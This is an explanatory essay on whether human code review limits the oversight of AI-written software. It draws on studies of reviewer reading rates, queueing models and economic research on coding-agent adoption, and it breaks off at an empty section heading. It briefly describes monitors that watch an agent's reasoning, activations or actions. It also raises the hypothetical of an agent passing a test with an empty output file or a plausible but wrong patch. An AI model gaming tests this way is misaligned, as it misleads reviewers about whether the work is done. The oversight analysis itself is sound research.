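# Human code review as a limit on overseeing AI-written software

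## What code review does and why it matters for overseeing AI

In code review, someone other than the author reads and judges a change to a program before it joins the main code. It became a formal discipline in 1976, when Michael Fagan published a procedure for inspecting code at IBM, with separate stages for planning, preparation, inspection and rework. Most teams now use a lighter version, in which a colleague reads the change, leaves comments, and approves it or sends it back. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, puts the time spent on review at ten to fifteen percent of developers' working hours in large organisations.

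Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace with coding, without anybody planning for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. At the companies that use AI most, engineers now produce code faster than reviewers can read it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its products and systems, and its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic fairly cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they do measure how much reviewers have to read.

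### From request to release

Suppose a customer complains that the export button in a web application does nothing. An engineer gives the complaint to a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes and runs code over many steps to finish a software task. Monperrus describes such an agent as a loop in which a language model calls tools to open files, edit them and run commands, receives the results, and tries again until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Here the agent might find the code behind the button, reproduce the failure, edit three files and run the program again.

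It then opens a pull request ("change" for short), a set of proposed code edits submitted for approval before they join the main code. The reviewer sees the change as a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code.

Automatic checks start at once. A server builds the program and runs its test suite, a set of programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. One test might press the export button and confirm that a file appears. Other tools perform static analysis, which inspects code for faults without running it. A few projects also use formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property. Some companies add an AI reviewer at this stage. At Anthropic, one reads proposed changes before they can be merged. Trębacz's talk on OpenAI's system, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that a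 model reviews every pull request in the company's internal repositories.

Then a person reads the change. Drawing on earlier research at Microsoft and Google, Monperrus lists four purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing style and conventions, passing knowledge between colleagues, and keeping the team aware of how the code is developing. To find defects, the reviewer must compare the change with a specification, a statement of what the software must do. In this example, the specification is a customer's one-sentence complaint. The agent could pass the test by producing an empty file. This would be a plausible but wrong patch, a change that looks right and passes the available tests but does not do what was required. The repaired button could also contain a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something it should not. For example, it could export other customers'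 records to anyone who edits the web address.

Two rates measure the mistakes of a reviewer, human or AI. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong changes the reviewer approves, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct changes the reviewer rejects. A reviewer in a hurry can keep the false alarm rate at zero by approving everything, but the false acceptance rate is then 100%.

After approval, the engineer merges the change into the main code and deploys it, which means putting it into use. Many teams deploy to a small share of users first and roll back to the previous version if something breaks.

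Review is therefore often the last point at which a person can stop a change before it affects anyone, but there are many other ways to monitor an agent. Trębacz lists monitors that follow a model's written reasoning, its internal activations, or its actions just before they take effect, and favours code review partly because developers already use and trust it. The stakes are higher at an AI company, because the code under review includes the code that trains the next model. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 2024 consensus statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They argue that approval means nothing if the person giving it does not understand the work.

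### Scalable oversight and the million lines of code

Well before coding agents existed, researchers called this kind of difficulty scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. Definitions differ in whether they emphasise that human attention is scarce or that it may not be enough. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues framed the problem in 2016 as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight when training a model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) described it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, includes both concerns: frequent human evaluation is expensive, and complex behaviour is hard to evaluate at all.

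As early as 2022, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* named finding all the flaws in a large codebase as a task that people would struggle to evaluate. It also mentioned a set of coding tasks, still being developed, that unassisted evaluators could not judge reliably.

The best-known statement of the problem is in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023), which imagines a superhuman assistant that generates a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code followed the user's intentions, whether the model answered questions about it honestly, or whether it was safe to run. The paper focuses on how this affects training. Developers shape models partly by rewarding the outputs that human raters prefer, and if the raters cannot judge the output, nobody knows what the model will learn from the ratings.

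The million lines of code were a thought experiment about models that did not yet exist. The researchers' experiments instead used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor, trained a stronger model on its labels, and measured how much the stronger model outperformed it. On language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a GPT-2-level supervisor performed close to GPT-3.5's level after the researchers added a term to the training objective that favoured confident answers. The method worked poorly on the task closest to real practice, predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

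Earlier oversight studies had mostly asked judges multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories they had not read. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) studied model-written code instead, on the grounds that writing code was among the most economically important uses of language models. Code also suits oversight research because a single wrong line can cause a failure in a program long enough to exhaust a reader.

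In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) noted that models already generate vast amounts of code, but still treated millions of lines that people cannot parse as a future possibility. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of it exceeds what experts can understand. If they are right, the first problem to arrive is too much ordinary code, rather than the unreadable code described in early writing on scalable oversight.

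### Capacity and competence

Code review can fail because reviewers lack the capacity or the competence to check the work. Review capacity is the amount of changed code that the available reviewers can read carefully in a given time. Competence is the ability to tell a right change from a wrong one, given enough time to read it.

The maintainers of the OCaml programming language turned down an AI-generated change of 13,000 lines. Osmani writes that the code was not necessarily bad, but that nobody had the capacity to review such a large change.

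The standard example of a fault missed for lack of competence involves no AI. OpenSSL is a widely used encryption library, and its random number generator needs an unpredictable starting value, or seed, from which programs derive secret keys. In 2006 a maintainer of the Debian operating system disabled two lines in that generator to silence warnings from a tool that looks for memory errors. Princeton CITP's *The Debian OpenSSL Bug* explains that those lines collected almost all of the unpredictability, and that without them only 32,767 seeds were possible. An attacker can try all of them. According to *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco* (2008), the fault went unnoticed for almost two years. The two lines take a few seconds to read, but seeing what they did required knowing how the generator gathered its seed, and a lighter workload would not have given reviewers that knowledge.

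A rough way to tell a lack of capacity from a lack of competence is to ask whether the reviewer would find the fault with unlimited time. If so, the problem was capacity. Some cases look like incompetence but turn out to be a shortage of time. Trębacz describes dismissing comments from OpenAI's automated reviewer as mistaken, then discovering after an hour of close study that the comments were right. Trębacz had the knowledge to judge them, but nobody who faces a hundred changes a day can spend an hour on each.

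The two failures can also make each other worse. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a causal theory from a sample of 3,100 blog articles and forum threads by software practitioners. The theory centres on reviewer skill and review depth, which is the attention a reviewer applies. In this theory, a heavier load lowers depth, and shallow reading gives reviewers less of the practice that builds skill, so a team that is short of time may later lack the judgement to review well. The theory also holds that AI-written code is harder to judge even at full effort, because no human author formed an intention that the reviewer could ask about. The theory rests on what practitioners report and argue, and Agarwal and colleagues offer it as a set of hypotheses to test.

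### What would show that capacity binds

A binding limit is the constraint that currently determines how much can be done, so relaxing any other constraint helps little. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) takes this idea from Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints in production management and applies it to software: generating code faster does not raise the output of the whole process while review stays as slow as before.

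When agents submit more changes than reviewers can read carefully, the team releases only as many as the reviewers read, and the rest join a backlog. With 40 submissions and 25 careful readings a day, the team releases 25 changes and the backlog grows by 15. If the agents submit twice as many, the team still releases 25, and the backlog grows by 55. Adding a reviewer who reads five a day raises releases to 30. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) reports that the open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. Many changes in such a backlog can never be merged because the code around them has changed. Ronacher notes that some projects respond by limiting what they accept for review, for instance by automatically closing pull requests from people the maintainers do not yet trust.

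That calculation assumes that reviewers keep reading carefully, and they may not. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the choice using two costs. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result stays high or rises, because it depends on scarce experts and on how long the consequences take to show. The paper predicts that the pressure to automate will lead firms to deploy unverified work despite this gap. In code review, this means approval without inspection, where a reviewer accepts a change without reading it closely enough to find its faults. A team that works this way can have no queue, so a short queue alone is little evidence that changes are being reviewed carefully.

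If review capacity is the limit, unread changes would pile up and waits would lengthen, which companies have begun to measure. Reviewers would also read less closely. Bodkin and colleagues looked for this in the public repositories of 224 organisations. They found that people still formally reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes in mid-2026, as in early 2024, but their comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by more than half. This suggests less careful reading, though AI-written code may simply be wordier, and a reviewer who reads every line of a longer change might leave the same few comments. The strongest evidence would come from an experiment that first sped up the agents, then sped up review, and measured releases each time. If only faster review increased releases, with reading no shallower and faults no more common, review would be the limit.

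Other findings would suggest that review capacity is not the limit. The volume of code might rise while review queues and depth of reading hold steady. Extra reviewers might not raise output, because the delay lies in working out what the customer wants or in slow automatic checks. The software developer ezyang (2026) advises maintainers to let agents repair failed checks and do the mechanical part of reviewing, so that human review bandwidth becomes the limiting factor. This advice would be pointless if review were always the limit already. If reviewers with ample time missed as many faults as hurried ones, the problem would be a lack of competence.

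Teams may also adapt. Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 in their sample of public projects had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen towards the roughly 14% usual for human-written changes. They warn that such comparisons can reverse depending on which defensible method is used, such as whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer.

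### The case that software is easy to oversee

Code is arguably among the easiest kinds of AI work to supervise. An engineer can run a program on a thousand test cases overnight in an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm, then release it to one percent of users and restore the old version within minutes if needed. Nobody can test a legal opinion or a corporate strategy this way. Checking code can also take less work than writing it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the written companion to the talk, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) observe that producing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting a wrong one usually takes a few well-aimed checks. Their automated reviewer caught a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. The test covered only faults that people had already identified,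 so it could not show which faults both people and the reviewer had missed.

Monperrus goes furthest and proposes to end mandatory human review for routine changes. Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, and that a person who approves agent-written code because it looks right and the tests pass adds only the appearance of assurance. People would still review high-risk changes, novel designs, and regulated code for which a named person must answer. The paper relies on existing evidence and reports no new experiment. If the argument is correct, review capacity may well be the binding limit on how fast companies deliver software, but the limit would be harmless because companies could drop the step that causes the delay. Osmani takes a position in between, in which the amount of code people read depends on the damage a fault could do. They would read little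 of the code for a prototype without users and a great deal of the code for a payments system.

Ronacher raises a different objection, that machines cannot carry responsibility, so as long as somebody must answer for the software, somebody has to understand it. Tests and rollbacks also have practical limits. Tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. Rolling back a change works only once somebody has noticed a problem, and it does not undo what has already happened. The flaw in Debian's encryption software went unnoticed for almost two years, and restoring the two missing lines did not fix the weak keys that people had already created and were still using. Bodkin and colleagues see a similar danger in the code that trains AI models, where a flaw can pass into the finished model. Even if someone detects it, removing it means training the model again.

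## How much code a person can review carefully

The main studies of how fast people review code appeared between 1976 and 2018, before coding agents existed, and examined code written by people. The reading rates range from about 125 to more than 500 lines an hour, partly because some programs are harder to read and partly because "review" could mean anything from a formal meeting to a colleague's quick look.

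### Reading rates before coding agents

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how IBM inspected operating-system code in teams of four: a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester. Each member first studied the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour. The team then went through it together at about 150 lines an hour. Fagan advised limiting sessions to two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that, and holding at most two sessions a day.

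These rates don't reflect the total time spent, since four people went over the same lines twice. For every thousand lines, each person spent eight hours preparing and nearly seven hours in meetings. The whole team spent about 59 hours, which works out to 17 lines per hour of work.

In one IBM project, inspections of the design and the code together caught about two thirds of all the errors reported during development, before anyone ran the program. At the insurance company Aetna, inspections of a business program of 4,439 statements caught 82% of the errors found, and no errors turned up in the first six months of use. The Aetna team read much faster, at 539 lines an hour in its code inspection meetings. Both figures leave out errors that nobody noticed, and Fagan warned that IBM's figures would not hold everywhere.

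Thirty years later, a study at Cisco measured lightweight review. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. SmartBear, which ran the study, reported in CM Crossroads that reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines in changes longer than 200 lines. It advised people to read no more than 200 to 400 lines in a sitting, at no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It suggested that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code at all.

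SmartBear also sells the review tool that Cisco used and publishes the Cisco team's recommendation of it on its website. With this in mind, Conley read the full write-up and found some weak points, described in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*. The tool's own defect records were unreliable, so SmartBear counted defects in a random sample of 300 reviews, and 61% of those reviews had found none. Reviewers who read faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases, but the study had no control group.

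SmartBear also found that reviewers caught around 15 defects an hour regardless of the length of the change, which complicates the link between reading speed and defects found. At that rate, someone reading 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per thousand lines and someone reading 600 finds 25, simply because the same number of defects is spread over more code. Reviewers may also have sped up when the code was simple and had few defects. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study could not show what share the reviewers missed. The limits of 200 and 400 lines are sensible rules of thumb, but the evidence does not show that careful reading breaks down at those points.

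A review that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the change beforehand, and reviewers found almost no defects in those changes. SmartBear concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. Conley suspected that the notes had made the reviewers less critical.

*A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) combined data from several hundred inspections with the results of later testing. It modeled how the effort spent per thousand lines of code related to the inspection's effectiveness, and the model was then used to recommend reading rates.

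Google kept changes small. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about nine million changes reviewed there between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change modified 24 lines, and more than a tenth modified only one. Most changes had a single reviewer, and the median developer reviewed four changes a week. Developers spent an estimated average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing (median 2.6), based on five weeks of activity logs from late 2016. The study did not test how many faults they missed, so it shows only how much reviewing they did, which may be well below what they could have done.

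An average of 3.2 hours is 8% of a 40-hour week, less than the 10 to 15% that Monperrus attributes to this study. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) cites a survey in which developers reported spending an average of six hours a week on review, or 15% of a 40-hour week, although self-reports may be less accurate than logs.

### What reviewers find when they have time

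Even unhurried reviewers mostly find ways to make code easier to maintain. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) covers nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by university students. The students had plenty of time. On average, they spent 88 minutes preparing to review 188 lines, or about 128 lines an hour, which is close to Fagan's rate.

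Excluding false reports, Mäntylä and Lassenius found that 77% of the defects in the company's reviews and 85% of those in the students' reviews did not affect what the program did. These defects made the code harder to understand or change, for example through uninformative names or functions in the wrong place. Programmers had already run quick tests on the code, so they had probably fixed some functional defects before the review.

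Studies at larger companies had similar results. Czerwonka and colleagues report that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft indicated a possible defect, while at least half concerned long-term maintainability. According to Monperrus's summary of a 2013 study at Microsoft by Bacchelli and Bird, finding defects was a main reason for doing reviews, but most comments dealt with style, small improvements and questions about what the author intended. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues asked developers about one of their recent changes, and only 2 of the 44 who replied said that the reviewer's comments had found a bug.

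The title *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* overstates this evidence. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* rightly points out that the share of comments about defects is different from the share of defects that reviewers catch. The studies at Microsoft counted what reviewers wrote but did not count the defects they missed. If each review drew four comments, 15% would still mean six possible defects in every ten reviews. The blog also cites research in which reviewers found roughly one defect every ten minutes during their first hour of reviewing each day, as long as they read fewer than about 50 lines in that time.

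Fagan's much higher success rate is compatible with the later results. Fagan's teams inspected code before any machine testing, when many simple errors remained. They also counted a condition as an error only if it would make the program malfunction or miss its specification, whereas Mäntylä and Lassenius counted anything the reviewers agreed was a departure from quality.

More reading time does not guarantee that reviewers will catch the most important faults. Sadowski and colleagues note that earlier research found understanding the code to be a major difficulty in review. A reviewer can spot a badly chosen name by reading a single line, but noticing that a calculation is wrong may require knowing how several other parts of the program use the result.

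### From reading speed to review capacity

A simple formula gives a team's review capacity:

capacity = reviewers × hours per day × lines per hour

Six people who each review for one hour a day at 300 lines an hour can read 1,800 lines a day. If the team produces 1,400 lines a day, they can read everything and have room for 400 more. If output grows by 30%, to 1,820 lines, a backlog builds up by 20 lines a day.

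The formula assumes that one person reads each line once. Capacity halves if every change needs two reviewers, or a second full reading after corrections. The formula also leaves out the unchanged code that a reviewer has to read to make sense of a change. The largest uncertainty is the reading rate, as the same six people show when they each review for an hour a day:

| Kind of reading | Lines per person per hour | Team capacity per day |
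|---|---|---|
| Full inspection of systems code by teams of four (Fagan) | 17 | about 100 lines |
| One person reading systems code at the preparation rate (Fagan) | 125 | 750 lines |
| Lightweight review, slower recommended limit (CM Crossroads) | 300 | 1,800 lines |
| Lightweight review, faster recommended limit (CM Crossroads) | 500 | 3,000 lines |

An output of 1,400 lines is almost twice what the team can read at 125 lines an hour, but less than half of what it can read at 500. Whether the team can keep up therefore depends on how difficult the code is and how closely someone needs to read it.

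Reviewers can add hours more easily than they can read faster. If the six reviewers spent about 38 minutes a day on review, as Google's developers did, they would get through roughly 1,150 lines at 300 lines an hour. With Fagan's maximum of two two-hour sessions a day, they would get through 7,200, if they could keep up the pace for all four hours. So a company whose agents have taken over much of the coding could review about five times the original 1,400 lines by moving its engineers' time into review. An eightfold increase like Anthropic's would mean 11,200 lines a day, which is more than the six could review.

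Companies may not make that shift even when they can. Fagan observed in 1976 that the immediate pressure of work tends to push inspections aside unless managers schedule time for them. Entropic Thoughts instead suggests that teams producing more than about 300 lines per developer per day review the most important 300 and leave the rest unread. That keeps the reading careful, but someone has to decide which lines are important before anyone has reviewed them.

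### Why delays grow before capacity runs out

Changes begin to pile up well before a team reaches its capacity, because they do not arrive at even intervals. Suppose the average change is 100 lines long, so that the six reviewers can complete 18 reviews a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submitting a change to the end of its review is:

average time = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

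The service rate is the number of reviews the team can complete in a day, here 18, and the arrival rate is the number of changes submitted in a day. With 14 submissions a day, the average delay is 1/(18 − 14), or a quarter of a day. With 17, it is 1/(18 − 17), or a full day. The delay quadruples when submissions rise by about a fifth, even though the team can still review everything it receives. At 18 submissions a day, the queue has no stable average length and tends to keep growing.

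A team needs spare review capacity to recover from busy periods. If eight extra changes arrive one afternoon, a team with room for four more reviews a day clears them in two days. A team with room for only one more needs eight days, and another busy afternoon may well come before then.

This model, called M/M/1 in queueing theory, assumes that changes arrive at random and independently of each other. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The reviewers act as a single pool that handles one change at a time in order of arrival, and the average arrival and review rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. The model also assumes that nobody gives up on a change or skims to clear the backlog.

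Real teams don't meet most of these assumptions, but the delay still climbs under more realistic ones. If the six people work separately and each can complete three reviews a day, the average time from submission to finished review is about 0.45 days with 14 submissions a day and 1.2 days with 17. The wait before anyone starts reading grows about sevenfold, from 0.12 to 0.85 days. These waits would be even longer if agents submitted many changes at once.

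Companies reported substantial review delays before coding agents arrived. Czerwonka and colleagues give a median of about 24 hours for a change to receive all its approvals, with many taking days or weeks. They add that after a long wait, authors find it harder to return to a change and fix it without introducing new defects. Google's median for the whole process was under four hours. At Meta in early 2021, the median change waited only a few hours, but the slowest quarter could wait as much as a day longer.

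A change can wait a long time because its reviewer is asleep or has forgotten about it, so a long wait does not prove that reviewers lack time to read. When Meta introduced automatic reminders about neglected changes, the average time in review fell by 7%. The company also tracked how long reviewers spent looking at each change, because pushing for shorter waits could encourage them to approve changes without inspecting them.

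### Why hiring helps slowly

A team that produces more code needs to add reviewing time roughly in proportion to keep delays under control. With 30% more code, the team of six would need two more reviewers working the same hours and reading at the same speed. But a new reviewer does not read as well as an experienced one, because judging a change depends on knowing the code around it.

Czerwonka and colleagues found that when reviewers had never seen a part of the code before, code authors considered only 33% of their comments useful. By the third review of the same part, the share was about 67%, and by the fourth it matched the project's long-term average. Entropic Thoughts estimates from these figures that one or two hours of reviewing is enough to become familiar with a codebase.

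That is probably too optimistic for subtle faults. An author may welcome a suggestion about naming that required no deep knowledge, and the usefulness of a newcomer's comments doesn't show what the newcomer missed. Someone could have reviewed four changes to OpenSSL and still not have known why the two lines that Debian's maintainer disabled were essential.

Newcomers also have to learn each part of a large codebase separately. At Google, the number of files developers had edited or reviewed kept growing over their first 18 months. Google's review tool favours reviewers who have recently worked on the files in question, so requests tend to go to experienced people. New developers also add to reviewers' work, since changes by people in their first year typically drew more than twice as many comments as those of longer-serving colleagues.

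People learn a codebase by reviewing changes to it, and also by making changes themselves and finding out what breaks. If agents make most of the changes, new reviewers will get less practice making them, and may take longer before they can take over some of the experienced reviewers' work.

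## Whether AI-written code is outpacing review

Coding agents opened 110 million pull requests in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. That was more than 40% of all pull requests there that month, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). These totals do not show how many of the changes needed a careful reading, since some belong to hobby projects with one developer and no reviewer. Two groups of economists have looked for better evidence by following code further on its way to users, one using company records and the other using individual developers' accounts.

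### What happened when companies adopted agents

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from Jellyfish, whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The records combine GitHub activity, tasks in the work-tracking program Jira, calendars, staff data and use of three AI tools (GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026.

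The firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could use a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in September. Between those months, the trend at the second firm approximates what would have happened at the first without agents. If pull requests rise by 30% at the first firm and 7% at the second, the estimated effect is 23 percentage points. The study averages many such comparisons.

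This method works only if the firms would otherwise have developed similarly. Chen and Stratton argue they would have, because the adoption date depends heavily on how long a firm's purchasing, legal and security checks take, which has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. But if a firm tightens its review rules when it brings in agents, the method cannot separate the two effects.

In the August version, agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The estimated increases from earlier AI assistants, which suggest code but do not carry out whole tasks, were only 12% and 5%, and neither was statistically significant. These figures are averages over whole firms, including engineers who never used the tools, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

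Finished work grew much less. Chen and Stratton measured it by counting resolved Jira issues, which are tasks that a team closes once the code is in use. The count rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks might have become bigger, which would hide some of the growth. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each task, and found no change in the average predicted time.

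The paper's abstract attributes the gap to code review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the August version, reports that after adoption the average review took 49% longer and each change drew 35% more comments. It also reports that reviewers asked for revisions to about 25% of changes, up from 13% before adoption.

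A new version of the paper, dated November 14, extends the data to August 2026. It covers 445 million events and 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from the podcast Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same numbers of engineers and firms. The November results below come from Woodruff's account.

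| Effect of adopting agents | August version (Chen and Stratton; Pipeline Mag) | November version (Woodruff) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Time in review | +49% | +56% (from submission to approval) |
| Comments per change | +35% | +39% |
| Resolved Jira issues | small rise, not significant | +14%, borderline significant |

The November sample has 63 fewer firms and five more months of data, so the larger effects may come from better agents, a different mix of firms, or both. Finished work now seems to have grown as well, though only by about a third as much as the code.

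Woodruff reports that changes waited 60% longer for a reviewer and that the review then took 59% longer. A shortage of reviewing time would produce a longer wait. A longer review could mean that each change takes more effort to judge, or that it goes back and forth with its author more often.

Firms responded by moving people into review. Chen and Stratton estimate in the November version that labour spent on coding fell by 23% and labour spent on review rose by 43%. The August version found no measurable effect on the total number of employees, so there is no sign that firms also hired more people.

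Oddly, this did not shorten the waits. Review labour grew about as fast as the lines of code and faster than the number of changes. If each change had taken as much work to review as before, and any reviewer could have taken it, the queues should not have grown. Perhaps each change now takes more work, or perhaps the estimate of review labour is a poor measure of reading time. The extra reviewers may also have been unable to take over the changes that were waiting. In the November data, someone who already knew the code carried out 83% of the reviews. In an interview with Chen and Stratton, one junior engineer described a project on which only one senior colleague could approve changes and got to the junior's work about once a week. More reviewers elsewhere in the company would not have shortened that wait.

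The November version also found no significant change in the number of bug reports per developer. Earlier the same week, Woodruff had written that most teams cope with the volume of changes by approving them without inspection, and that their releases break more often. Woodruff withdrew both claims after reading the paper, and now argues that the queue is a sign that reviewers are catching faults and sending changes back.

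That is a reasonable reading of the averages, but bug reports are a weak measure of safety because they include only the faults that somebody noticed. Woodruff adds that the paper has no data on outages, and that companies that pay to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most. An average can also hide teams that merge changes without reading them.

### From lines of code to releases

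In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers, using their public GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit and run code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone and return a finished pull request.

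People often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, when they would have written more code anyway. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the previous weeks and had also opened a pull request on the matching day. They took the comparison developer's data from exactly one year earlier, because a developer who appears not to use AI today may be using it privately.

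They then tested the method on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on coding activity, while adopting Docker, a program for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%. The rise for interactive agents was 109%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of it.

The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related edits, and a release is a version of the software packaged for users.

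| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured |

Together, the three generations of tools raised commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%. Quartz (2026) compared the 741% increase in lines of code with the 20% increase in releases and attributed the difference to human bottlenecks, but review can explain only part of it. The study counted pull requests when developers opened them, so the gap between the 741% increase in lines and the 65% increase in pull requests arose before any reviewer had seen the code. Some of that gap probably exists because agents tend to use more lines for the same job. Review could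 have contributed only to the remaining gap, between the 65% increase in pull requests and the 20% increase in releases, along with the other steps before a release.

The rows of the table also cover different groups of people, because to calculate a percentage change, the researchers had to exclude anyone who had produced none of that type of output before adopting the tool. The analysis of commits includes 17,346 people who adopted Claude Code, but only 8,242 of them are in the analysis of pull requests and only 2,800 in the analysis of releases. Many of the excluded developers may work alone and save their code straight into the project, with no formal review to slow them down.

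The percentages also overstate how much extra code there is to review, because they count each developer equally. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The most active quarter of developers, who write most of the code, gained 62% from interactive agents and 7% from autonomous ones. These are still large increases for a reviewer to handle, but much smaller than 180%.

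Many of the extra changes were merged. The number of pull requests merged each month in GitHub's public projects grew steadily from 2019 to 2024, then rose well above that trend from early 2025. The increase in releases grew gradually after developers adopted agents, as one would expect if software takes time to finish, so some of the gap may close later.

### Why unlimited code has a limited effect

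Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of production in stages. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort from a person or AI. When AI does the work at a stage, the usable output is either what the AI produces or what people can review, whichever is smaller. If an agent writes 50 changes and its user has time to review 20, only 20 count. The model thus assumes that unreviewed work is worth nothing, so it cannot represent a company that releases code without reading it.

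How much of a gain passes from one stage to the next depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, a stage needs its inputs in fixed proportions, such as one driver per car. Above one, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity at 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for the human work needed to turn it into a product.

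If the amount of incoming code is multiplied by A and the human effort stays the same, the model gives:

output multiple = [s × A^ρ + (1 − s)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, so ρ = (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The share s measures how strongly the stage's output depends on the incoming code, before the increase. Suppose for illustration that code and human effort count equally, so that s is 0.5. Doubling the code then gives:

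[0.5 × 2^(−3) + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5625^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. As the amount of code grows without limit, output approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26, times its original level, so even infinitely fast agents could raise output at this stage by only 26%.

Under the same formula, human effort is the binding limit after the code has doubled. Another 10% of code then adds about 1% to output, whereas 10% more human effort adds about 9%.

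The shares in this example are illustrative. Demirer and colleagues estimated a share of 0.75 for code, which gives a 43% gain from doubling it and a ceiling of 59% for a single stage. A gain in writing code passes through five more stages before release and shrinks at each one. Starting from autocomplete's 228% increase in lines, the model predicts about 54% more files, 30% more commits, 19% more pull requests, 13% more projects and 9% more releases. These predictions are fairly close to the measured gains, except for pull requests, which rose 11%.

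The close fit is not very surprising, because the researchers chose the share and the elasticity to match those same five results. They used only the data on autocomplete, which works at a single stage. For interactive agents, the model's predictions for files, commits and pull requests are about two thirds too low, presumably because agents also help with the later stages. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and treat the elasticity as suggestive. The model assumes every stage has the same elasticity, so 0.25 does not measure review in particular. It also holds human effort fixed, but Chen and Stratton found that firms moved people from coding to review.

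Chen and Stratton simulated the years to 2031 using a model in which AI changes both the amount and quality of code. According to Woodruff, output rises by 58% and then levels off if review continues at its present pace. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341%, to almost three times the level in the first scenario.

The simulation's reliability depends on the assumption that today's relationships will last for five more years. Its data begin in 2021, before the first widely used AI coding assistant came out. But Woodruff sensibly warns, based on the simulation, that managers who see how much output depends on faster review may speed it up by lowering the standard for approval instead of making changes easier to understand.

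### Whether each change is getting larger

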